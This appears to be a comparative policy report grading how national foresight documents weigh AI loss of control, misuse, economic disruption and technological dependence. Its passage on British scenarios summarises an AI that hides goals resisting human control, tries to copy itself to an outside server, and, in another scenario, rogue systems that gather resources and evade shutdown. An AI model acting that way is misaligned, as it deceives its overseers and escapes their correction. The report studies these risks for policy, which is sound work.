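Brazil's intelligence agency makes dependence on foreign technology a priority and leaves loss of control out of its chapters on AI. Russia's government has broadly similar priorities, but the other four countries are harder to summarize. The table grades their documents on the priority scale. A cell has two grades when planners and a safety or security body give a risk different weight.

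| Country | Loss of control | Misuse | Economic disruption | Technological dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mentioned (NISTEP's twelfth survey, 2026) | Examined (twelfth survey) | Examined (twelfth survey) | Mentioned (education ministry slides, 2025) |
| South Korea | Absent (KISTEP's first-year results, 2026); mentioned (Korea AISI forecasts, 2025–26) | Absent (KISTEP); prioritised (Korea AISI) | Examined (AI Future Strategy Council, 2026); mentioned (Korea AISI) | Prioritised (Sixth Basic Plan, 2026); mentioned (Korea AISI) |
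| China | Prioritised (TC260 framework 3.0, 2026) | Examined (framework 3.0) | Mentioned (TC260 framework 2.0, 2025) | Prioritised (15th Five-Year Plan, 2026); mentioned (framework 3.0) |
| Russia | Mentioned (HSE and Sber foresight, 2024) | Examined (HSE and Sber) | Absent (HSE and Sber) | Prioritised (National AI Strategy, 2024 version) |
| India | Examined (AI Governance Guidelines, 2025) | Prioritised (Guidelines) | Prioritised (Roadmap for Job Creation, 2025); absent (the Guidelines' risk categories) | Mentioned (Guidelines) |
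| Brazil | Absent (Brazil 2050 interview summary, 2025, and ABIN's AI chapters, 2025) | Mentioned (Brazil 2050); prioritised (ABIN) | Absent (Brazil 2050); mentioned (ABIN) | Prioritised (ABIN) |

KISTEP has finished only the first year of its round, so its grades in the table may rise. China has no grade for foresight because CASTED's account of its method includes no results for AI topics. Japan's grade for dependence is generous, since the ministry's slides refer only to "economic security" in general. South Korea gets the top grade for dependence because its plan funds a remedy, namely Korean AI models and the processors to run them.

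### A hard case: Japan's singularity topic

Japan's grade for loss of control is the most borderline in the table. NISTEP's Delphi survey includes a topic on measures to respond to a singularity, which on a quick reading seems enough for a grade of "examined".

But the topic may not be about loss of control. An expert who was certain that people could always switch AI off might still rate the topic "very high" for other reasons. The topic on disinformation is much more clearly about a risk, because an expert who saw no danger in disinformation would have little reason to want to stop its spread. NISTEP therefore asked directly about misuse but not about loss of control.

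In all the scenarios the AI works as intended, so they don't explain what the singularity measures were for. "Mentioned" is therefore the safer grade. The grade depends on what the organisers asked, not on how the experts answered, so a small change of wording would have raised it. If NISTEP had asked about a method for shutting down AI systems that disobey their operators, the risk would count as examined even if the experts had scored it low. The higher grade is still defensible, because the fear of losing control is one of the main reasons to prepare for a singularity.

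### What the grades have in common

Misuse is the only risk that every country examines or prioritises in at least one document. Dependence gets the top grade in four countries, more than any other risk. The exceptions are Japan and India. India is the more surprising exception because its guidelines note that a few global players hold the computing power, data and models.

The grades for loss of control span the whole scale, from prioritised in China to absent in Brazil. No foresight exercise does more than mention the risk. The two higher grades, for China and India, both come from guidance on AI safety and governance. But bodies that look for threats don't necessarily consider loss of control, as ABIN and the Korean forecasts show.

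The grades in the middle of that column are less certain than those at the ends. Japan's could be one step higher, and so could South Korea's, because one Korea AISI forecast includes a scenario about the long-term behaviour of autonomous AI. If both grades rose, four of the six countries would examine or prioritise loss of control, instead of two. China would still rank highest and Brazil lowest.

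Two risks can also share the top grade even when the commitments behind them are unequal. China prioritises both loss of control and dependence, but its framework on loss of control has no legal force, while the state spends large sums on self-reliance. If the scale measured only spending, dependence would rank well above loss of control even in China.

### Two opposite fears about the economy

"Economic disruption" can mean either planners' fear that AI will take people's jobs or their fear that the economy will fall behind without it. These fears call for opposite policies, since a government worried about jobs may want companies to adopt AI more slowly, while one worried about growth wants them to adopt it faster. The grades cover only harm caused by the spread of AI, so they leave out the fear of falling behind. If they included it, Russia would no longer be graded "absent", because its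 national strategy aims to raise sales of AI services fivefold by 2030.

NITI Aayog has both fears and wrote a separate roadmap about each. European planners also worry about growth. *The futures of artificial intelligence* (2026), a foresight report from the European Union's Publications Office, describes AI adoption in Europe as uneven and attributes this to fragmented markets, limited access to data, skills shortages and investment gaps. One of its three strategic priorities is to strengthen competitiveness through adoption.

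Both fears come true together in "Transformation Economy", a scenario in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) in which British companies adopt AI very quickly. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the workers AI replaces find new work. People therefore spend less, which cancels almost all the growth AI should have brought, and much of the profit goes to companies abroad.

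NITI Aayog's growth model assumes that displaced workers all find new jobs. Take again the sector with 100 workers who each produce $10,000 worth of goods a year, where AI takes over 20% of the work:

| What happens to the 20 displaced workers | Sector's output |
|---|---|
| All find equally productive work | $1.2 million |
| Half find equally productive work | $1.1 million |
| Half find work and produce a fifth less | $1.08 million |

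The gain from AI falls from 20% to 8%, even before any drop in consumer spending. The British scenario is about a different economy and is not a forecast, so these numbers don't predict what will happen in India, but they show that a planner who misjudges employment will also misjudge growth.

### Britain's scenarios

The British government's scenarios, published in June 2026, are the newest Western foresight in this comparison. The Government Office for Science wrote them with the science and technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to Korea AISI. Foresight and AI safety specialists therefore worked on a single document, whereas in South Korea they publish separately.

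In 2023 the office chose five major uncertainties about AI and defined two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. It checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the new edition, the office rewrote all five scenarios and made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, because the old set had mixed up how widely people use AI with how AI affects jobs.

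Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. A high score for security means people keep control of AI and misuse is limited. Even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond the systems of mid-2026.

| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Security | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
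| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

"Take-Off" is mainly about loss of control. During training, the leading AI system picks up goals that its makers never intended, including resisting human control. It hides them so well that each fix seems to work. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but its developers are in an arms race and dismiss the concern. By 2030 it runs critical systems, and people approve recommendations that they barely understand.

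"Open Frontier" is more unusual, because people lose control of AI even though progress has slowed. Anyone can download and alter models almost as good as the best. Operators sometimes lose control of them because of faulty goals, sabotage or failures that spread among several agents. The rogue systems then run vast numbers of copies, gather resources and evade shutdown. NISTEP's closest topic links the danger to AI that surpasses humans, but in this British scenario skilled people are still better than AI at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work.

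The scenarios prioritise loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. They also examine dependence, mostly in "Transformation Economy", where two American companies supply the leading systems that most users rely on.

These grades are high partly because a document entirely about AI has more room for each danger than a survey of 836 topics like NISTEP's Delphi. TC260's framework is therefore a fairer comparison than the Delphi. Canada tried a similar exercise in spring 2025, when its Privy Council Office and the think tank CIGI held a one-day event. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, though it calls its findings preliminary.

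Britain's Government Office for Science also deliberately left largely benign futures out of the 2023 edition of its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. It added "Augmented Growth" in 2026 for balance. Both editions assume that the British government does nothing new in response, so that officials can test policies against the scenarios. The 2026 edition gives no probabilities and is not a statement of policy. The top grade for loss of control therefore shows that British planners want officials to think about that risk, but does not show that ministers expect it.

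Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, has also raised the danger. In the service's annual threat update in October 2025, he spoke of the need to consider AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as quoted by the House of Lords Library, and added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". A passage in a speech counts only as a mention, but ABIN's chapters on AI contain nothing equivalent.

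### The United States gives up its twenty-year outlook

American intelligence officials published Global Trends, a public forecast of the coming decades, from the late 1990s. The last edition, from 2021, looks ahead to 2040. Its technology chapter, *Structural Forces*, mentions "runaway AI" once, in a list with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence calls such events improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but thinks planning for them would still help.

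The chapter says more about other dangers. The office expects AI to disrupt the global labour force by creating some kinds of work and eliminating others, and it recommends retraining. It warns that authoritarian governments will use data to monitor and control people, that deepfakes could inflame social tensions, and that AI in warfare could lead to misuse or accidental escalation. The chapter predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of current American thinking.

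No newer edition exists, because Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, cancelled the 2025 report and closed the team that wrote it. Gabbard's office said that the draft broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials said the report was cancelled because of its findings about climate change, which had become awkward for the Trump administration. Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, denied that the series ever had a political agenda. The cancellation ended the government's regular public long-term outlook on AI, although the dispute was not about AI.

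The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) still publishes its Annual Threat Assessment, which, like ABIN's first two editions, mainly covers the following year. In its AI section, the agencies call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines", and they want careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before wide deployment. They don't explain how people might lose control. They give more space to China's aim to replace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, and to the advanced chips that only a few regions can make.

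| Western document | Loss of control | Misuse | Economic disruption | Technological dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science: scenarios, 2026 | Prioritised | Prioritised | Prioritised | Examined |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence: technology chapter, 2021 | Mentioned | Examined | Examined | Mentioned |
| U.S. Intelligence Community: AI section, 2026 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Examined |

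### Europe's dependence on American suppliers

The European Commission, like ABIN in Brazil, treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a priority. Its *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) notes that three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control about 70% of the European Union's cloud infrastructure. It warns that too much dependence of this kind could expose Europe to service failures, espionage and economic coercion. The report treats strategic autonomy as one of the Union's main challenges and suggests using public procurement to favour European suppliers.

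The Commission also sees danger in AI itself. According to CADE's *The EU's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, a summary by a digital policy project, the Commission thinks frontier AI is advancing faster than any earlier technology and bringing new security challenges. In the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, experts advise on how Europe could better "access, choose, control and benefit from" any frontier model. Because "control" appears beside access and choice, it probably means a customer's power over a supplier more than a person's power to stop a machine. The word has a similar double meaning in Chinese and Russian plans.

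The Commission's foresight has faced criticism like Momotova's of the Russian plans. The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body, says in its *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* that the Commission stays too close to current politics. It wants future editions of the Commission's report to use several sharply different scenarios and to deal with radical disruptions. The Commission describes its own 2025 report as transitional and promises a full range of foresight methods from 2026. It took comments on its plans for the 2026 edition until January 2026, according to Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*.

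In the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios for AI capabilities, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They interviewed experts, extended past trends and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four. They give no probabilities, and the paper does not represent the official view of the OECD or its members. The priority scale doesn't suit their work, which describes capabilities and leaves governments to prepare for the effects.

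In their lowest scenario, Hobbs and colleagues, who used information up to October 2025, thought that AI might stay near its level at that time until 2030, but it has already advanced a great deal since. Four months after the paper came out, the British office published scenarios in which even the slowest progress leads to much more capable systems. It cited measurements by the evaluation group METR of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. The length of these tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

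Delegations from Brazil and India commented on the OECD paper, which includes a variant about superintelligence. Some Brazilian officials have therefore considered the possibility of AI far beyond human ability, even though ABIN's chapters on AI don't discuss losing control of it.

### Is the pattern peculiar to these six countries?

The Western documents differ on loss of control. The two American ones have the same grade as the Japanese, South Korean and Russian ones, and Britain has the same grade as China. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, do not fit the expectation that Western governments worry about runaway AI while others worry about growth.

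Concern about dependence seems more closely related to a country's place in the AI industry than to its politics. The European Commission, Brazil and Russia all buy technology that they would struggle to replace, and all treat dependence as a priority risk. American officials worry about losing their lead and about where chips come from. Japan and India don't fit this explanation well, and neither does China, which makes competitive models but needs foreign chips. A handful of documents is too few to establish this link.

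Britain is the outlier because it gives all four risks high grades in one document. This shows that a government foresight office can include loss of control without neglecting unemployment or cyberattacks.

### A survey of foreign policy experts

Official documents show what governments chose to publish, while surveys can show what informed people expect. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what the world of AI would look like in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report these results:

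| What the experts expect by 2035 | Share |
|---|---|
| Fragmented governance of AI | more than 80% |
| Non-state actors gain leverage over states | 75% |
| A serious accident is the likeliest trigger for change | more than 70% |
| Frontier AI companies are the most powerful non-state actors | almost 70% |
| Productivity gains go mostly to advanced economies or a few private actors | 68% |
| Dozens of states and other actors can develop frontier AI | 54% |
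| Only a few actors can do so | 46% |
| Domestic institutions keep up with AI | 5% |

The experts' main concerns included labour market disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to regulate them. Their expectation about productivity supports the fear in Brazil that the AI race will divide countries for a long time. Of the experts, 64% also think poorer countries will benefit meaningfully only if developers move to kinds of AI that need much less data, energy and computing power.

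The near-even split over who will be able to build frontier AI matters for the whole comparison. If only a few companies and states can build it, everyone else's dependence on them will be a lasting problem. If dozens can, dependence should ease, but many more developers will have to keep their systems under control and away from criminals. The British scenario "Open Frontier" illustrates this trade-off, scoring highest of the British scenarios for access to AI and second lowest for security.

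The survey is weak evidence of what the six governments think. Brandt and Segal give no breakdown by country, so a result could mainly reflect American opinion. Most of the questions they report are about power and governance, and foreign policy experts may know less than engineers about whether an AI system could resist shutdown. The percentages also measure what respondents expect, not which risks they would put first. An Indian and a Brazilian official could both agree with the 68% who expect rich countries to take most of the gains, but the Indian official could conclude that India should adopt AI faster and the Brazilian that foreign companies should face stricter audits.

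## Whether silence about loss of control is a judgement or a product of method

No foresight exercise in the six countries does more than mention loss of control over AI. The experts may have considered the danger and thought it unlikely, distant or less urgent than other problems. Or they may have had no way to report it, because of what the organisers asked and how the organisers combined the answers. A government learns something about the danger from this silence, and has some reason to spend its money elsewhere, only if its experts made such a judgement.

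How much silence proves depends on how easily a real worry would have shown up. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a group of experts is worried about loss of control and that it isn't, and that an unworried group would always be silent. If the method would hide a real worry eight times out of ten, silence should raise the reader's estimate that the experts are unworried only slightly, from 50% to 56%:

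1 ÷ (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.56

If the method would hide concern about loss of control only one time in ten, the estimated probability that silence reflects a judgement should rise to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91%, though the two studies could look the same in print.

The best evidence of a judgement would be low scores from many experts who were asked directly about the danger. China has something close to this, since a state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape control but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The best evidence that the method is responsible would be the same experts raising the danger in one study but not in another. Korea AISI fits this description. Its staff work on loss of control in other projects, but its quarterly forecast, which counts keywords in the news, barely mentions it. For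 Japan, the most useful evidence would be a list of the topics that the Delphi panels discussed and rejected.

### Questions about hopes and budgets

In its invitation to experts, NISTEP described the topics of the twelfth survey as things that people hope to see achieved by 2055. Loss of control could therefore appear only through a technology that protects against it. The panels included such a technology for disinformation, so the wording made dangers harder to include but did not exclude them. The panels may have thought loss of control too remote to deserve a topic, or may not have thought of it.

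Japanese surveys used to ask about harm directly. Two NISTEP researchers, 横尾 and 黒木, described the change in a 2020 discussion paper. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the organisers assumed that science and technology would improve society, and listed ethics, politics and culture among the obstacles to new technology. In the 1997 and 2001 surveys, experts could say that a topic raised concerns about the natural environment, safety, or ethics, culture and society. By 2015 NISTEP asked only whether a topic required ethical consideration. In 2019 experts could recommend work on ethical, legal and social issues as one of several policy measures.

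横尾 and 黒木 suggest that the newer questions reflect a view of technology and society as partners instead of opponents. That may be a healthier attitude, but it also meant that experts answering the 2024 questionnaire could no longer mark a technology as a threat to safety, as they could in 2001.

Planning from a desired future can also narrow people's thinking. Around 2000, NISTEP shifted from asking mainly what society technology would create to asking what technology a desirable society would need. In its overview of the tenth survey, NISTEP warned that people who work backwards from social goals may consider only what they already expect and overlook problems that technology could bring. It gave the example of information technology, whose rapid growth led to data leaks and online crime.

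Sponsors reinforce the tendency by asking what to fund. According to NISTEP, the Delphi is meant to identify science and technology that will matter to Japan over the next 30 years or so and that the country should start promoting now. China's CASTED looks for technologies that can meet market demand, and the Russian study by HSE University and Sber looked for likely breakthroughs. Experts can answer such questions only by naming something to build. A researcher who believes that nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI may therefore have less to propose than anyone else on a panel, even if they are the most worried.

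### What a median leaves out

Suppose 100 experts estimate when the first serious loss of control over AI will happen. Eighty answer 2050 and twenty answer 2028, so the median is 2050. A common measure of spread is the gap between the first and third quartiles, the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way through the list in date order. Both are also 2050, so the gap is zero. A ministry that saw only these figures would think the experts were unanimous, although a fifth of them expected a serious loss of control within a few years. An expert who put the chance of such an event at 10% could not say so, and would probably answer "never" or "don't know".

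The second round of a Delphi can further hide early warnings. *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測の詳細分析* (横尾 and 小柴, 2016) measured the second round's effect in Japan's tenth survey, which had 932 topics. Of the 4,309 experts who answered the first round, 1,933 also answered the second. The forecast date moved two or three years later in about a fifth of the topics, and the range of dates narrowed in around half, often to about five years. Experts who had given very early or very late dates tended to give less extreme ones in the second round. About a tenth of those who had answered "never" or "don't know" now gave a date.

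Importance ratings hardly changed between rounds, and 96% of individual answers stayed the same. So if a worried minority disappears from the importance scores, the cause is averaging, which would hide it even after a single round. Dropouts may matter too. 横尾 and 小柴 found that, overall, experts who left after the first round differed more from those who stayed than the two rounds' results differed from each other. More than half of the respondents left in the tenth survey and about a fifth in the twelfth, so the effect was probably smaller in the twelfth.

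Japan has already lost one early signal in this way. A few months before physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some survey respondents suggested an early breakthrough was possible, but the combined results could not show it. To preserve such minority views, NISTEP used the first-round answers as its main results in the tenth survey. For the twelfth, it analysed only the second-round answers, though it conceded in its briefing that this method may miss breakthroughs.

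横尾 and 小柴 still think repeated rounds are useful for emerging subjects, because few people know such subjects well and even those who do are unsure of their answers. Both recommend finding enough qualified respondents and adding workshops or other ways to collect opinions.

### Upheavals that NISTEP ruled out

For the eleventh survey, NISTEP assumed no world war, no ruinous large-scale disaster and no major change in the international environment, as it told a ministry committee in May 2019. The 22 people who wrote the basic scenarios worked under a similar assumption. The assumption is a reasonable way to give thousands of respondents the same background, because a forecast about batteries would be hard to interpret if some experts were thinking of peacetime and others of a world war.

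The assumption still allowed familiar hazards, and topics on local downpours and volcanic eruptions were among the highest-rated in the first round. But a severe loss of control over AI would be a ruinous disaster, so an expert who followed the assumption would have left it out even if they thought it likely.

The Covid-19 pandemic soon showed the weakness of this assumption. 小岩井 (2026) reports that when NISTEP repeated the survey in 2021, a sensor for detecting infections rose to sixth place in importance. Japan had needed the sensor before the pandemic too, but experts rated it much more highly after living through one.

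Some participants in the eleventh survey had wanted to think about shocks. At a workshop on Japan's future, they imagined 50 societies, including "a society that can absorb the unexpected", which plans for the long term on the assumption that unforeseen events will happen. Seven specialists later commented on the scenarios, and NISTEP recorded among their points the need to study large problems that people can already imagine.

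It is unclear whether NISTEP kept the rule for the twelfth survey. Its briefing sets out the aims, panels, questions and answer options without mentioning war or disaster, but it is short and could easily have left the rule out. The scenarios are better evidence that NISTEP at least relaxed the rule, because each theme had to include a story of collapse. The rule is therefore unlikely to explain why no AI escapes control in those scenarios. The writers could have made loss of control the cause of a collapse, but they chose dependence and social division instead.

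### Where silence is informative

The same omission can mean different things in different studies.

| Study | Could experts have reported the danger? | What the omission suggests |
|---|---|---|
| NISTEP's Delphi | Only through a protective technology or a comment | Little about the respondents, more about the panels that wrote the topics |
| NISTEP's scenarios | Yes, as a cause of collapse | The writers found other dangers more likely or more interesting |
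| KISTEP's megatrends | Hardly, since there are only five broad headings | Very little |
| Korea AISI's forecasts | Only if it was prominent in the selected news | Little about what the institute's experts think |
| ABIN's threat assessment | Yes, through open-ended questions | The agency gave it low priority, overlooked it or kept its assessment secret |

Of these, ABIN's report is the most likely to reflect a judgement, because the agency asked outside experts open questions about technology and was free to choose which threats to include. Japan's Delphi survey is among the least likely, because its 4,761 experts answered questions that others had written. Nobody clearly asked them about loss of control, so their silence doesn't show that they dismissed it.

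### How often Delphi forecasts come true

The success rate of about 70% for Japan's first five surveys was fairly steady. For the first four, Cuhls gives 69%, 68%, 73% and 66%. But the figures combine full and partial successes, and the balance between them has changed. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* includes assessments made about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully achieved | Partly achieved | Not achieved |
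|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28% to 10% may reflect a change in the topics rather than worse forecasting by the experts. From the third survey on, more topics were about explaining a phenomenon or bringing a technology into wide use. Wide use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so assessors often chose "partly achieved".

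This is a respectable record for forecasts that look up to 30 years ahead, but it covers only the topics on the list. A survey could get 70% of its topics right and still miss the most important event of the period. According to Cuhls, most other countries gave up such forecasting in the 1970s because it had failed to foresee the oil shock, while Japan decided that keeping its information up to date was all the more important. The record is a reason to take Japanese experts seriously on batteries or flood defences, but it cannot show how well they would have judged a danger that was not on the questionnaire.

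### Forecasts from 2024 and the AI of late 2026

Two topics in the twelfth survey show how quickly answers about AI can become outdated. General-purpose AI at or above the level of experts scored 79 out of 100 for importance, and AI that can form hypotheses and then test or prove them scored 72. 岸本 and 富澤 report these scores but not the forecast years, so the dates can't be compared exactly. The answer options still show how much warning the survey could have given.

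Experts answered between June and September 2024. They could say that a topic had already been achieved, or choose "2030 or earlier", one of five five-year periods up to 2055, "2056 or later", "never" or "don't know". Forecasts for the first six years after the survey therefore all fell into a single category.

AI systems can already do much of what the hypothesis topic describes. *Trends in AI for Science 2026* (2026), by the Japanese public think tank JST-CRDS, reviews AI in research as of late 2025. Amano Enzyme's lecture *AI for Science時代の科学技術・イノベーション戦略*, which draws on that report, says AI has moved beyond data analysis to generating hypotheses and searching for good experimental conditions. The lecturer also distinguishes AI that helps researchers from AI that carries out research itself. Since then, AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

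The topic on expert-level AI is harder to judge because "general-purpose" is such a broad term. The best models now outperform most specialists in mathematics and much of programming, but they still fail many projects that a competent freelancer would complete. Someone reassessing the two topics today would probably mark both as at least partly achieved.

An expert who chose "2030 or earlier" in 2024 was therefore broadly right, but the answer was of little use to a ministry that needed to know whether it had one year or six to prepare. A forecast of the late 2030s would have misled the ministry more seriously. Even experts who correctly expected so much to change within two years could not have warned of it using these options.

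The METR measurements that the British government cites in its scenarios show the speed of that change. The length of the software tasks that leading models could complete rose 180-fold in the 23 months to February 2026, doubling roughly every three months:

12 hours ÷ 4 minutes = 180 ≈ 2^7.5, and 23 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 3.1 months

At this average rate, task length doubled once between the start of the survey's first round and the end of its second. NISTEP published the final report in March 2026, a month after METR's measurement period ended. If NISTEP keeps to its five-year cycle, it will next collect answers around 2029. Until then, officials will rely on the views of people who had seen only the AI of 2024.

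Officials do use the results in this way. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reproduced charts from the final report as its technology outlook, in a document that gives 1 June 2026 as the date of access. The document's chart on the "light and shadow" of technology's effects on people and society comes from the Cabinet Office instead.

A five-year delay does little harm for most of the 836 topics. An expert's view of how to strengthen a river embankment, for example, will probably still be useful in 2029. For AI, NISTEP's roughly yearly questionnaires to specialists are a partial remedy. They are meant to supply the next survey with more up-to-date views, but they collect promising ideas rather than worries.

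### Foresight as a guide to investment

Defenders of foresight can reply that its purpose is to guide investment and that it does this well. Cuhls gives an example from 1972, when Delphi results led Japanese ministries to encourage companies to back the fax machine. Research programmes take many years, so they need an outlook that doesn't change with every new AI model. NISTEP would gain little by asking thousands of experts about flood defences every month.

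Other organisations can watch for sudden danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters who answer questions every month. In the round from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked them about AI timelines and about AI's effects on people's ability to solve problems, make difficult decisions, form relationships and think creatively. The question about these abilities is close to the worry about dependence in NISTEP's scenarios, and the institute can repeat it as soon as AI changes.

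This is a good reason not to expect a five-yearly survey to work as an alarm, but it doesn't justify leaving out control of AI. Scientists may need a decade to learn how to keep very capable systems under control. A monthly panel could warn that such systems were close, but by then it would be too late to start the research. Defenders of foresight say its task is to decide what to start ten years early. The division of labour also works only if the faster organisation's findings reach the people who set research budgets, and South Korea's quarterly safety forecast has no formal route to them.

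### Methods that would register the danger

The simplest remedy is a scenario exercise that treats control as one of the uncertainties. NISTEP's researchers have known of such a method for years. *科学技術予測の深化とグローバル展開* (斎藤, 横尾, 浦島 and colleagues, 2016) presents four scenarios, which vary by whether society learns well or badly and whether its control over technology is strong or weak. Because the method covers every combination, two of the four scenarios must describe weak control, even if every participant thinks it unlikely.

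Planners can also write a scenario for an improbable event because it would do great damage. In a 2024 talk on the twelfth survey, 岡村 said that the oil company Shell had used scenarios to foresee a possible oil crisis. A company can prepare for such a crisis without believing it will happen. The British government's "Take-Off" scenario, in which a leading AI system hides its resistance to human control, applies the same approach to AI.

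A national risk register deals with probability more directly. For each danger in Britain's National Risk Register, officials describe a reasonable worst case and then rate its likelihood and its impact separately. The separation matters for rare disasters. Suppose one danger has a 50% chance of causing $1 billion of damage and another has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion:

0.5 × $1 billion = $0.5 billion

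0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

The rare danger has twice the expected harm of the other. If a Delphi survey asked when each would happen, most experts could reasonably answer "never" for the rare one, and it would drop out of the results.

Risk registers can also miss risks. Pandemic influenza was near the top of the British register for years, yet the country was badly prepared when a coronavirus arrived instead. The 2023 edition included AI among its long-term risks, but its examples were disinformation and lost competitiveness. Officials still have to think of a danger before they can rate it, and estimates for events that have never happened are partly guesswork.

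NISTEP could improve its Delphi survey without replacing it. Along with the median, it could publish the share of experts who gave very early dates, and it could divide the years to 2030 more finely for AI. It could also bring back the 1997 and 2001 question about harm, and ask how likely and how severe the harm would be. If thousands of experts could then mark AI that surpasses humans as a threat to safety and few did, that would be evidence that they were not worried.

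## What the differences mean for international coordination

In November 2023, all of the six governments except Russia's signed a warning that people might fail to keep control of advanced AI. The foresight exercises in these countries at most mention that danger. Diplomats can evidently agree to language that their own country's long-range studies don't support. This makes agreements easier to reach, but it also raises doubts about whether governments will honour them once they require sacrifices.

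### What the six governments have signed

The 2023 warning comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which 28 countries and the European Union adopted at a summit in Britain. The signatories write that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But they leave each country free to classify risks and choose rules to suit its own circumstances, so a government could sign without changing any policy.

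The signatories also promised to support a network for research on the safety of frontier AI. In November 2024 a smaller group of governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Japan and South Korea were founding members, but China, Russia, India and Brazil were not.

Brazil, Russia, India and China belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI that calls for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans". They want developers to design systems so that people can detect and prevent fraud, cyberattacks and other misuse, and they worry about lost jobs. Their stated fear about artificial general intelligence is that a few actors will own it, which could deepen inequality and "create new forms of technological dependence". They don't discuss a system that its owners cannot stop. The statement's guidelines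 exclude military AI.

All six governments endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries among the endorsers, including the United States. The declaration covers access to AI, growth, science, skills and energy use. On security, the endorsers recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not mention loss of control.

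| Agreement or body | Which of the six take part | Position on human control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | All except Russia | Warns of unintended problems of control |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Japan and South Korea, as founders | Members cooperate on testing AI models |
| BRICS statement (2025) | Brazil, China, India and Russia | Humans should have the final authority |
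| New Delhi declaration (2026) | All six | None |

### How well foresight predicts diplomacy

Russia's diplomacy largely matches its foresight. Its plans mainly address dependence on foreign technology, and both texts it has joined stress national sovereignty. Its absence from the Bletchley Declaration is weak evidence of its position, because Britain did not invite it.

Japan's national survey treats AI as a partner and says little about controlling it, but Japanese diplomats have done much more to address AI's risks. Japan signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and, as chair of the G7 in 2023, started the Hiroshima AI Process, under which AI developers report how they manage risks.

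South Korea has a similar gap between its foresight and its diplomacy, which follows its AI safety institute more than its foresight office. KISTEP's first-year results do not list loss of control separately, but the country hosted the second AI safety summit in May 2024, and its safety institute works closely with its counterparts abroad.

China's diplomacy matches its safety guidance, which treats loss of control as a priority. MIRI notes that in 2023 the foreign ministry supported United Nations talks on an international institution to govern AI. The ministry's July 2025 action plan again called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", and a year later Xi Jinping warned about loss of control.

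India's mismatch is the reverse of Japan's. A government committee examined loss of control in November 2025, but the declaration from India's summit three months later left it out. The declaration's passages on growth, adoption and retraining are much closer to NITI Aayog's roadmaps.

Brazil signed the Bletchley warning about control, but ABIN later left the subject out of its chapters on AI. Brazil is more consistent about inequality. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). ABIN likewise fears a lasting division between rich and poor countries.

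The mismatches arise partly because science ministries and planning offices usually commission foresight, while foreign ministries and safety institutes handle most AI talks. Foresight can play little part in negotiations even in climate policy, where governments have used long-range models for decades. CGEE found that foresight appeared only "tangentially" in the preparatory meetings for COP30, the UN climate conference that Brazil hosted in 2025. It probably has no more influence on AI talks, which are much newer.

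When 90 governments must accept a text, they tend to drop any passage that one of them dislikes, so the New Delhi declaration is better evidence of what the most reluctant endorsers would tolerate than of what India thinks. The Bletchley signatories were fewer and could be more specific, but they promised little that would require them to give anything up.

### The UN dialogue and China's new organisation

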